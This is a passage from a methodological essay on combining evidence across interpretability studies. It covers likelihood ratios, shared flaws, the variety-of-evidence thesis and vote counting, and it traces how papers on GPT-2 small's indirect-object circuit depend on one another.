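Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure called the mesosome. Later experiments, which Schupbach cites as a standard case, revealed that its presence depended on how researchers prepared the sample, and biologists concluded that the preparation had created it. More micrographs of samples prepared the same way would have shown more mesosomes. The effective number doesn't capture this sort of dependence well, because the studies are all informative if the method works and all uninformative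 if it doesn't, rather than having slightly correlated errors.

A constructed example shows what follows. Each study is positive with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, as before. But there is a probability of 0.1 that the method the studies share has a flaw that makes it return positives regardless. For n positives in a row, the likelihood ratio is

[0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ] / [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ].

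The next table gives this ratio, along with the probabilities of the claim and of the flaw for someone who started with even odds on the claim.

| Positives in a row | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim | Probability of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

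The ratio rises at first because a sound method seldom returns several positives for a false claim. By the third positive, that possibility contributes only 0.007 to the denominator, so nearly all of the denominator is the 0.1 from a possible flaw. Further positives can't reduce this 0.1, since a flawed method always returns them. They do reduce the numerator, because a sound method misses a true claim one time in five. Its chance of returning ten positives in a row is only 11%, while a flawed method is certain to do so. A long run of positives therefore becomes evidence that the method is flawed, in which case its results don't depend on whether the claim is true.

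The ratio falls only because the sound method sometimes misses true claims. If it never missed one, the ratio would keep rising towards 10, which is 1 divided by the probability of the flaw. With or without misses, a flaw with a probability of 0.1 keeps the ratio below 10 however many studies use the method.

The effective number of studies would greatly overstate this evidence. Two results have a correlation of only 0.02 if the claim is true and 0.29 if it is false. Even with the larger correlation, the formula counts ten studies as 2.8 and gives ten positive results a ratio of about 20, ten times the correct value.

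If three methods have separate flaws, each with a probability of 0.1, one positive from each method gives a combined ratio of 2.9 × 2.9 × 2.9, or about 25. After three positives from one method, a fourth from the same method lowers the ratio from 5.2 to 4.6, while a positive from a new method with its own separate flaw raises it to 15.

### Whether varied evidence always supports a claim better

The general form of this advice is the variety-of-evidence thesis, according to which more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann argued that the thesis has exceptions in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) and in a book the following year.

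In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser and returns a positive with probability a, whatever the truth. A researcher has one positive report and can get another from the same instrument or from a separate one that is equally likely to be reliable. Positives from two instruments provide more support than two from one only if 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1. When the instrument is probably unreliable and a randomiser would rarely return a positive, two positives from the same instrument provide more support.

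For example, suppose r and a are both 0.2 and the report bears directly on the hypothesis. One positive has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Two positives have a ratio of 5.1 if they come from separate instruments and 7.25 if they come from the same one. A randomiser would return two positives only 4% of the time, so a repeated positive is good evidence that the instrument is reliable, and if it is, both reports are true. A second positive from a separate instrument is weaker evidence that the first is reliable.

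In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objects that unreliable sources in science rarely behave like this. Someone who calculates a correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer both times, even if the correlation is a poor guide to the causal question. Claveau also cites the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 seemed to measure neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a systematic error, so repeating the experiment with an identical setup would have convinced nobody. The ICARUS experiment used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could give a correct result if the fault was in OPERA's detector, as it was according to the eventual official explanation.

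Claveau therefore replaces the randomiser with a systematic bias. An unreliable source now always returns positives or always returns negatives, and a is the probability that it always returns positives. A second result from the same source must then match the first, so it adds no evidence. The table compares the likelihood ratios under the two assumptions.

| | r = 0.2, a = 0.2 | r = 0.8, a = 0.5 |
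|---|---|---|
| One positive | 2.25 | 9 |
| Two from one source, which randomises if unreliable | 7.25 | 17 |
| Two from one source, which is biased if unreliable | 2.25 | 9 |
| Two from separate sources | 5.1 | 81 |

With systematic bias, fully separate sources are always better than a single shared one. But when Claveau lets sources partly share their reliability, the thesis fails again in a small set of cases. A little more independence can reduce the support for the hypothesis, though only if the probability that a source is reliable is below about 0.18. If such a source is also likely to be biased toward positive results, a second positive result can make the hypothesis less probable than it was after the first. Claveau suggests reading this as a warning against extremely weak sources rather than a refutation of the thesis.

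*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau and Grenier, 2018) undermines that defence. It still includes systematic bias, but distinguishes testing the same consequence of a hypothesis again from testing a different one. If the hypothesis is that a head copies names, one consequence might be that it attends to the name, and another that its output raises the name's logit. The hypothesis doesn't guarantee either consequence, and either could also be true of a head that does something else.

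In one of their examples, a consequence holds with probability 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. The source is reliable with probability 0.75, and if it is unreliable, its bias is positive with probability 0.33. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source doesn't change that probability if it is about the same consequence, but lowers it to 0.67 if it is about a different one. Each consequence is improbable even if the hypothesis is true, so a source that reports both is more likely to be biased. The probability of a positive bias rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the first report, and to 0.67 after a second report about a different consequence.

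The constructed example of a shared flaw has the same structure, and its first two studies are a special case of Claveau and Grenier's formula. In that example, the hit rate is high enough that the suspicion outweighs the support only from the fourth positive result on. Claveau and Grenier show that, with two reports, testing a different consequence can be worse than testing the same one only if the consequence is more specific than sensitive, that is, more likely to be absent when the hypothesis is false than present when it is true. Many useful tests are of this kind, and Claveau and Grenier cite a review of medical screening tests in which this pattern was the more common one.

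Claveau and Grenier find that two fully separate sources always provide more support than one, whether or not they test the same consequence. Testing a new prediction with an old source is riskier. Partial independence is even less predictable, since their numerical results suggest, but do not prove, that more of it can reduce support however much one trusts the sources. They conclude that the variety of evidence thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. Osimani and Landes compare such models in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* and reach a related conclusion, that the value of consistent results depends on how one thinks of unreliability.

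Error in interpretability studies is usually better described as systematic bias than as random error. An ablation that damages later parts of a model will damage them again when another group runs it on the same model and prompts. Random error matters too, because a new sample of prompts or another training run can change the result of a sound method. Repeating a study mainly addresses random error, while changing the method addresses bias. The more useful choice depends on which kind of error is more likely to explain the results so far. When several studies using the same method agree, that is usually bias, so changing the method is usually more useful.

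A third option is to calibrate the method on cases where the answer is known. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, archaeologists test a dating technique on artefacts that have the date carved into them. The interpretability equivalent is to run the method on a network with random weights, as the dead-salmon paper does. In the constructed example, a flawed method would return a positive there too, so a single negative would rule out the flaw and raise the ratio for three earlier positives from 5.2 back to 64. This assumes that the flaw would affect the random network in the same way, so a negative would not rule out a flaw specific to trained models.

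Theoretical reasons to trust a method also help if they don't depend on the claim being tested. Bovens and Hartmann show that when they do depend on it, greater trust in the method can make a positive result support the claim less. They find that trust is better based on a separate theory when the claim is already probable, but that an improbable claim can gain support from a theory tied to it.

### Ruling out rival explanations

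Schupbach argues that independence does not explain why varied results are convincing. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants, then powdered minerals, and they all moved. Physicists later varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin could argue that the movement must come from inside the fluid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

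These experiments were not conditionally independent. Suppose Perrin's hypothesis was false and the motion came from a vital force in living matter. Seeing one kind of pollen move would then make it much more likely that other kinds would move too, which violates the equation for "not C". Schupbach concludes that neither conditional independence nor Fitelson's condition describes what made the experiments valuable. He would also reject partial independence, since experiments that were almost identical except for the particles still served their purpose well.

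On his account, a new result adds to the earlier ones if the hypothesis predicts it and a rival that could also explain the earlier results predicts its absence. Observing other pollens tested whether the peculiar shape of Brown's first grains caused the motion, and observing minerals tested whether life did.

Schupbach also works out how much such a result adds. Suppose that, on the evidence so far, a claim has a probability of 0.5, one rival has 0.3, and all other possibilities together have 0.2. A new result is impossible if the rival is true and certain otherwise. It rules out the rival and raises the claim's probability to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. If the result had a probability of 0.3 under the rival instead of zero, the claim would rise to 0.63. If the rival had started at 0.02, with the claim still at 0.5, ruling it out would have raised the claim only to 0.51. The gain therefore depends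 on how plausible the rival was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier results.

The calculation differs when both explanations could be true at once. Brownian motion might have been due to molecules and a vital force together. But once either explanation accounts for the motion, the motion gives no further reason to accept the other. The observations of minerals ruled out the vital force, so the motion became stronger evidence for Perrin's hypothesis.

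On Schupbach's account, even a small change of method is worthwhile if it tests a rival explanation that has not been ruled out. Suppose that zeroing a supposed copying head prevents the model from naming the right person, and that one rival explanation is that zeros disrupt the later layers. Repeating the experiment on ten sets of names would not test this explanation, but replacing the head's output with its average, and changing nothing else, would. Conversely, two very different methods can fail to rule out the same rival explanation. If the right name always comes first in the prompts, an ablation and a probe may both succeed because the head tracks position instead of identity. Reversing the order of the names would then be more useful than trying a third method on the same prompts.

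This account is easier to apply than one that requires an estimate of ρ, because researchers can list specific rivals and design a test for each. But the list may be incomplete. A result that eliminates every known rival does not count against any unknown rivals, so they become more probable along with the claim. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of the account when the agreement is between theoretical models. Studies of neural networks are closer to Brown's experiments, since researchers can change one condition and observe what happens.

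Schupbach's account also fits with multiplying likelihood ratios, where the ratio for each new result depends on the earlier results. After one method has returned many positives, if the claim is still false, the most likely explanations are those that predict another positive from that method. A positive result on a test where those explanations predict a negative one is therefore unlikely if the claim is false, which makes its likelihood ratio large.

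### Why counting significant results fails

Readers often summarise a body of research by counting how many studies found a significant effect. This method, called vote counting, can give the wrong answer even when every study is sound and independent. Suppose a test detects a true effect only 30% of the time, because each study uses few prompts, and has a false-positive rate of 5%. If three of ten studies find a significant effect, a majority vote would reject the claim. But each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each negative result has one of 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. The combined ratio is 6³ × 0.74⁷, or about 25, which is strong evidence for the claim.

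If each study has only a 30% chance of a significant result when the claim is true, adding studies makes a majority vote less likely to support the claim. The chance that more than half of the results are significant is 4.7% with ten studies and about 0.1% with fifty, because the share of significant results tends to get closer to 30% as the number of studies grows.

Vote counting also discards the size and precision of each effect. Suppose two studies both find that ablating a head lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, with standard errors of 4 and 6 points. The first result is 2.5 standard errors from zero and the second only 1.7, so at the usual threshold of 1.96 one is significant and the other isn't. Counting votes gives a tie, although both studies found the same effect. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives a combined standard error of 3.3 points, which puts the effect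 3.0 standard errors from zero, so the second study strengthens the evidence even though its own result isn't significant.

Counting only the positive results has the opposite fault, because it treats a weak test the same as a strong one. Three independent positives with ratios of 1.2 each give a combined ratio of about 1.7, far less than the 20 from a single strong positive.

### How negative results enter the sum

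The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so on a logarithmic scale a positive result adds to the evidence and a negative result subtracts from it. In the ablation test with the 80% hit rate, positive and negative results are equally strong, so three positives and two negatives give a ratio of 4, the same as a single positive.

Most tests are less balanced. For the test with a 30% hit rate, about six negatives cancel one positive. A test that detects 95% of true effects but has a 40% false-positive rate has likelihood ratios of 2.4 for a positive and 0.08 for a negative, so one negative outweighs two positives.

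Weak negative results can add up, but only if the tests would fail for separate reasons when the claim is true. Quirke's attempts to move an operation between prompts left the detection rate of the transfer test uncertain. Suppose such a test detects a true effect 20% of the time and never gives a false positive. Ten independent failures on the same head would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. But the 20% might be an average, with an even chance that the design detects the operation 40% of the time or cannot detect it at all. The ratio for ten failures would then be 0.50, because a design that can't detect the operation would fail every time.

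A negative result can also strengthen the case for a claim. In the example of the shared flaw, four positives have a ratio of 4.6, but three positives and one negative have a ratio of 16. The negative rules out the flaw, because a flawed method would always return a positive. The three positives then count in full, and the negative cancels only one of them. The mixed results would still have the higher ratio if a flawed method returned positives 95% of the time, at 9.6 compared with 5.4 for four positives.

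Readers can use negative results this way only if they know about them. Suppose ten groups independently run the balanced test, three get positive results, and only those three publish. A reader who multiplies the three published ratios gets 4³, or 64, in favour of the claim. Multiplying all ten gives 4³/4⁷, or 1/256, which is strong evidence against it.

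## How interpretability papers depend on one another

A reader can multiply the likelihood ratios of several papers only if no single mistake could have produced all of their results. Interpretability papers often share possible sources of such a mistake. Many study the same few small models with the same prompts and software, and some accept an earlier paper's claim about what a component does without testing it.

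### What two papers can get wrong together

GPT-2 small comes from a single training run. Two papers that study it may both mistake a quirk of that run for a fact about language models. Wang and colleagues suspect, for instance, that the backup name movers exist because of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and that not every developer uses. Sharing a model is a weakness only when the claim is about models in general. Researchers who want to test a claim about head 9.9 of GPT-2 small have to use GPT-2 small. (The numbers give the layer and the head within it, both counted from 0.)

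Prompts built from one template can hide a rule's failure on other prompts. In the 15 templates of the Mary task, the wrong name always appears twice and the right name once. Wang and colleagues added a second mention of the right name by inserting a short sentence about Mary's day before John hands over the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase. In the altered prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original prompts do not contain. Every paper that uses only the original templates is unable to detect these effects.

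Two papers' findings can agree because they use the same ablation method, even if that method tests a question neither paper was meant to address. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) demonstrates this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to calculate what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection in it carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems to be part of the mechanism if its signal is replaced with zeros, which removes that information, but seems irrelevant if the signal is replaced with the one from another input, which changes nothing. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic circuit finders based on the second method against an answer key based on the first, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a key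 based on the same method as the finders, their versions of all three got everything right.

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices, such as which parts of the model to overwrite, what to overwrite them with, and at which tokens. No two of the seven earlier works they list match on all six. However, the study of how GPT-2 small completes ranges of dates differs in just one choice from each of two others, an automatic circuit finder and a study of how a model recalls athletes' sports.

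Papers that use the same software can share its errors. Wang and colleagues released their code in a library called Easy-Transformer, the forerunner of TransformerLens, which many later papers use. A bug or a default setting in such a library could affect all of them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that an established measure of how strongly one head feeds another changes substantially when researchers first simplify the weights with a standard preprocessing step. Two papers that both use this step could agree partly because of it. Similarly, a missing feature or a wrong label in a published SAE reappears in every study that uses it.

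Researchers who work together tend to choose similar prompts and to read ambiguous attention patterns the same way. They may also have left the same failed experiments unpublished. Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the 2022 paper on the Mary circuit and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed later study of one of that circuit's heads. But papers that share an author can still disagree. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports that several heads did not consistently match the role given to them in a 2024 paper with Prakash as first author.

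A paper that repeats a component's published label without checking it adds no evidence for the label and repeats any error in it. For example, head 2.6 of Pythia-160M had a published label as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked the label on 150 passages of varied text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

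Papers can also overstate the results they cite. *HydraHead* (2026), which uses interpretability tools to design a new attention architecture, cites the Mary circuit as establishing that attention heads are a fine enough unit to capture complex multistep computations. Wang and colleagues did not establish this, since they left the MLPs out of their main experiments, and the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all MLPs after the first layer.

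Labels from earlier papers can now also enter a new study because a language model has memorised them. Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of published circuits, and had it run experiments to work out what each component did. Its explanations often matched the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude directly about the Mary circuit, it listed the heads and their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary.

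The agent probably did not rely on memory alone, because its answers became much worse when the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones and the scrambled part exceeded 70%. Below that level, the answers barely changed, either because the real pattern was still visible or because Claude filled it in from memory. An AI agent's agreement with the literature is weak evidence of replication unless someone has ruled out recall.

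Selective publication creates a shared error by removing the papers that disagree. With a famous circuit, this can happen without anyone hiding a result. Yamagiwa and colleagues prefer their own measure of the connection between heads partly because it picks out the labelled heads of the Mary circuit more clearly than the older measure. If the new measure had failed to pick them out, they might reasonably have blamed the measure and kept improving it. Suppose that a new method agrees with a true label 80% of the time and with a false one 20% of the time. If researchers publish every agreement but only one in four disagreements, 94% of the published papers agree when the label is true and 50% agree when it is false. The likelihood ratio of a published agreement then falls from 4 to 1.9. If they publish no disagreements, it falls to 1.

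### The indirect-object task in GPT-2 small

The Mary sentence is an example of a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Miller and colleagues call the IOI circuit the most studied circuit in any language model, so it is a good case for comparing the number of papers with the number of tests.

Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output. They began with the heads that affect the logits directly. Three of these are the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), and the other two (10.7 and 11.10), which they call "negative name movers", lower the logit of the correct name. They then looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, found the four S-inhibition heads, and looked next for heads that feed into those four.

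The evidence is weaker for the heads found last. Wang and colleagues write that they did not have time for several checks on the duplicate token heads and the induction heads, including one of whether the weights of the duplicate token heads are suited to detecting a match.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This score does not single out the circuit, because a smaller version without the backup and negative name movers came closer, within 0.1 of the full model. The paper also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model to check whether the two still behaved alike. They did for random sets of heads, but a search for the worst sets found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original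 logit difference.

Ten later papers use this work, and two of them directly test whether the name movers copy the name. *MURANO* (2026) presents software for assembling interpretability experiments and uses it to repeat some of the original ones. When the researchers replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on a corrupted prompt, the name movers again had the three strongest negative effects, and the negative name movers had the two strongest positive effects. In a separate test of what the name movers write, the right name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 96% to 100% of cases. *MURANO* points out that this shows the heads tend to copy, but doesn't show that a head copied the answer on any particular run.

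The other direct test, *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), used a new method. It trained a small decoder that takes a head's activation and generates prompts that would produce nearly the same activation. The activation encodes whatever these prompts have in common. For one activation of head 9.9, all the generated prompts that came close enough had "Justin" as the indirect object, while other details varied. The method doesn't require choosing in advance which property to look for. However, the researchers trained the decoder on IOI sentences, so it could not show what the head encodes in other text, and they already knew the head's published role.

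Neither study shows that the model needs the name movers. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In *MURANO* it rose by 1%, from 3.484 to 3.520.

The study of copy suppression helps explain why removing these heads does so little. Wang and colleagues speculated that heads 10.7 and 11.10 work against the right answer to help the model hedge. McDougall and colleagues examined head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and propose that it suppresses words the model is about to repeat. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

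They supported this description in several ways:

- They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of the sample fitted the description.
- They calculated from the weights what the head would do if it attended to a single token. For about 85% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten that the head suppressed most.
- They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained.

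On the IOI prompts, the name movers promote "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary". The label "negative name mover" described that behaviour accurately but was too narrow for the head. The account also predicts that when researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress and so stop lowering the right answer's score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the later heads' compensation to this change in the two negative heads.

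This is the most independent of the later tests because it uses ordinary text and mostly new methods, though it shares a model and one author with the 2022 paper. However, it tests a different claim and takes the role of the name movers as given.

Other papers test the circuit as a whole. Miller and colleagues kept the model, circuit and templates fixed and changed only the ablation method. When they cut individual connections instead of overwriting whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, though they think this method best represents the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they replaced outputs with those from another prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every token position. Some versions gave scores below 0%.

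Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. A prompt's percentage can become very large when the model hardly prefers either name, which is probably why Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. The 87% therefore depends on the method of measurement as well as the circuit.

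*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looks for the smallest set of heads that is sufficient for the task. In GPT-2 small, at a threshold of 0.9, that set is three of the four S-inhibition heads and includes no name movers. No single head scores above 0.073, and no pair above 0.466. This doesn't contradict the original account, in which the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers. But the counts of heads that do the task are very different, three and 26, and each depends on what it means for a head to "do" the task.

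Haklay and colleagues also checked whether heads with the same label are interchangeable. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping head 10.0 with another name mover generally changed the predictions less than swapping it with a head from a different group. The published groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well a grouping fits these changes in predictions. The result supports the idea that the name movers share a function, but not any particular description of that function.

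The remaining papers mostly build on the labels. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the weights of different heads without running the model on any prompts. They found a strong connection from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6, as the circuit requires. They also repeated the original test for duplicate token heads and replaced head 0.10, one of the published three, with head 0.5, which scored higher. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) alters the output of two name movers by varying amounts and predicts how other heads respond, taking the heads' roles from the published circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses SAE features to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and describes the circuit for background.

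The table lists what each paper took from earlier papers and what it tested. The last column covers the claim that the name movers copy the right name.

| Paper | Reused | Tested afresh | Direct test of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Model | Task, head roles, whole circuit | Yes |
| McDougall and colleagues | Model, name-mover labels, one author | Role of head 10.7 in web text | No |
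| Miller and colleagues | Model, templates, circuit | Effect of the ablation method on the score | No |
| Huang, Panwar and colleagues | Model, task, circuit | What the heads' outputs encode | Yes, by a new method |
| Haklay and colleagues | Model, task, head groups | Whether grouped heads are interchangeable | No |
| Yamagiwa and colleagues | Model, most labels | Connections visible in the weights | No |
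| *MURANO* | Model, task, main methods | The same effects in new software | Yes, a repetition |
| *Every Ablation Is a Dose* | Model, task, circuit, labels | Responses to altered name movers | No |
| *Same behavior, different mechanism* | Model, task, most candidate heads | Smallest sufficient set of heads | No |
| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | Model, task | Features on prompts the model fails | No |
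| *HydraHead* | Published conclusion | Nothing about this circuit | No |

Three of the eleven papers directly test the claim. Two of these use nearly the same methods, so a flaw in the methods would affect both. The three papers therefore provide only two tests that could fail for different reasons, and both use the same model and type of sentence.

If all eleven papers counted as independent positives, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, their combined ratio would be over 4 million. The two tests alone would give 16. If there were also a probability of 0.1 that something about the sentences would produce a positive in both tests whether or not the claim was true, the earlier formula for a shared flaw would reduce the 16 to 5. These ratios are invented, but the proportions are typical when citations are counted as tests.

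The best additional evidence comes from work that did not start from sentences built on the 15 templates. In the 2024 inspection of all 144 heads, for instance, the salient features of one name mover head mostly concerned copying.

### Surveys and literature graphs

Few readers trace every paper like this; they are more likely to rely on a survey that lists functions with references. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts reported heads into four stages modelled on human problem solving, from recalling knowledge to preparing an answer. Such a survey is useful for finding out which functions researchers have reported. But the number of references beside a function is a poor measure of its support, since all eleven papers in the table could appear beside "name mover".

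A survey can also make a narrow result look general. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) calls it a key finding that many circuits are universal across models of different sizes and training runs. The only source it cites for this is a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which analyses attention-only models with at most two layers. A later paper that cites the survey for universality would add a reference but no evidence from other models.

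Databases that connect findings could lead researchers to make such miscounts faster, or could help prevent them. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes, runs and checks experiments on how AI models work. One agent retrieves findings and methods relevant to a new hypothesis from a graph of 13,000 studies, and the system adds the discoveries it validates to the graph. The overview of the system doesn't mention any record of which findings share a model, a dataset or an earlier source.

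This hardly matters when the graph is used to suggest hypotheses, and the system's hypotheses became less diverse when the graph was removed. It would matter if someone used the graph to judge how well supported a finding is, because a new result based on an old one could look like separate support for it. Every agent in the four case studies also ran on the same language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The system has some protection, because another agent checks whether supported conclusions hold up with different methods, datasets or models. To be useful for counting evidence, the graph would need to store what changed in each check and what stayed the same.

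A chemistry database explicitly records one kind of dependence between claims. In *AskChem*, Yan, Martiniani and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 2.4 million claims from 147,000 papers, and stored each claim with a quotation and a reference to its source. Links between claims are labelled with types such as "supports", "contradicts", "extends" and "derives from", so a reader can distinguish a claim that backs up another from one that was based on it. One of the researchers, a chemist, checked a sample of 148 links. Two were undecidable, and 143 of the other 146 (97.9%) had the right type.

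This figure measures how often the stored links are right, not how many are missing. The 171,342 links each connect two claims, so they involve at most about 343,000 of the 2.4 million claims. At least 85% of the claims have no link, and for them a missing "derives from" is only weak evidence of independence. The links also do not record when two claims come from the same sample or instrument but neither derives from the other. An interpretability graph would need to store the trained model, prompts and ablation method as separate fields, so that a program could find claims that share them.

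### Measured effects of dependence in other fields

Brain-imaging researchers have measured how much one form of double counting changes their results. Activation likelihood estimation, a common method for combining studies, represents each reported location as a narrow probability distribution and tests where distributions from different experiments overlap more than chance would predict. A paper often reports several experiments on the same people. If researchers count each experiment separately, one unusual group of subjects can look like several groups that agree.

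Turkeltaub, Eickhoff and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing Within-Experiment and Within-Group Effects in Activation Likelihood Estimation Meta-Analyses*, combined all experiments on the same group of subjects into one entry. This lowered the total likelihood values by 7–9%, shrank clusters and changed the relative strength of some. A separate correction, for several nearby locations reported by one experiment, accounted for only 2–3%. They concluded that earlier results were mostly sound but that pooling by group was more conservative.

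The correction would also suit interpretability, but it may have a larger effect there. A typical imaging meta-analysis includes many separate groups of people, so merging results from the same group changes little of the data. Nearly all papers on the IOI circuit examine the same network, so merging their results could leave few independent observations.

*Centralized Scientific Communities Are Less Likely to Generate Replicable Results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) took 51,292 claims from 3,363 articles about how a drug affects a gene, such as that a substance lowers the gene's expression. It checked whether a large automated experimental programme, independent of the original authors, found an effect in the same direction. The number of papers making a claim helped predict whether it would replicate, although the estimate for claims from several papers had a wide interval. Claims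 from a single paper replicated 19.0% more often than expected by chance (95% interval 16.9% to 21.2%), and claims from several papers replicated 45.5% more often than expected by chance (21.8% to 74.2%).

The researchers also compared 2,493 claims that each had two or more published findings. Claims were less likely to replicate if they came from centralised communities, where the same authors contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods, than if they came from more separate teams with more varied methods. The study was observational, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of claim that centralised communities investigate.

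Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2022), in *Prediction of Robust Scientific Facts from Literature*, applied this idea to claims that one gene regulates another. They collected findings by machine reading, compared them with high-throughput experiments, and built a Bayesian model that weights each finding by features of the research behind it. Claims were most likely to replicate when the research was scientifically focused but came from socially and institutionally diverse groups. The equivalent in interpretability would be several unconnected groups working on the same narrow question. Neither study included interpretability papers, so the direction of the effect is more likely to apply to the field than its size.

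### Grouping papers before counting them

A reader can apply the same principle to a claim about a component:

1. Write down the exact claim. Specify whether the component responds to the function, carries information about it, is needed for it or computes it, and in which model and what kind of text.
2. Set aside papers with no new measurement that bears on this claim, including those that use the component's label only as background or as a yardstick.
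3. For each remaining paper, record the trained model, prompts, ablation or patching method, output measure, software, SAEs and authors, and whether the researchers knew the expected answer. Keep the negative results.
4. For each pair of papers, look for a specific error that would make a false claim appear true in both. Put the papers in one group if such an error is likely.
5. Treat each group as one study when estimating its likelihood ratio, then multiply the ratios of different groups.
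6. Estimate the probability of an error that would affect every group, since this limits the combined ratio, and report the numbers of papers, tests and groups together.

Two papers belong in the same group at step 4 only if they share something that could cause the error in question. For example, a fault in the patching code of the TransformerLens library could affect two studies that used that code, but not a third that used the library only to load a model's weights. If sharing anything at all were enough, TransformerLens alone might put much of the field into one group.

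How papers should be grouped depends on the claim. If the claim is that the name movers in GPT-2 small copy names, it doesn't matter that the papers share that model. But all tests in GPT-2 small belong to one group, however varied their methods, if the claim is that language models in general solve the task with name movers. The table contains two tests of whether the name movers are necessary, by Wang and colleagues and in *MURANO*. Both knocked out the same three heads and found almost no loss, which is evidence against necessity, so counting them as papers in favour would be misleading.

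Grouping papers by the errors they might share requires judgement. Two careful readers may disagree about which errors are likely, but they can at least see where they disagree. Counting papers without grouping them also requires an assumption, that no two papers share an error.

One might object that shared models and tasks make results comparable. If every group chose its own model, sentences and ablation, nobody could tell why two results differed. Miller and colleagues could attribute the changing scores to the ablation only because they held everything else fixed. Yamagiwa and colleagues needed a published list to compare with their own to find a better candidate than head 0.10. A standard test case also limits researchers' freedom to choose favourable examples. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses the IOI circuit for this reason, after testing components its authors had selected.

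The objection is right about how to design experiments. Brown's tests with different particles were easy to interpret because so little else changed, but each also tested a specific rival explanation. Repeating a study with the same model, sentences and ablation method can reveal only coding mistakes and chance results. When two studies share a setup, a disagreement between them is easier to interpret, but agreement supports the claim only against explanations that the new study could have exposed.

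Results from two papers that use a task of the same name may not be comparable either. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses the IOI task partly so that readers can compare its results with earlier work. It reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the prompts right and describes this as in the expected range, but Wang and colleagues report 99.3% for the same model. They count a prompt as correct when the model scores the right name higher than the other name. The 79.7% figure probably comes from a stricter measure or from different prompts, and a reader has to find out which before comparing the two papers' findings about the model's internals.

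## What a result in another model adds

Testing a claim about what a component does in a second model guards against quirks of the first, but researchers have to decide which part of the second model to test. Even if head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies names, there is no reason to expect head 9.9 of any other model to do the same.

### Why head numbers don't carry over

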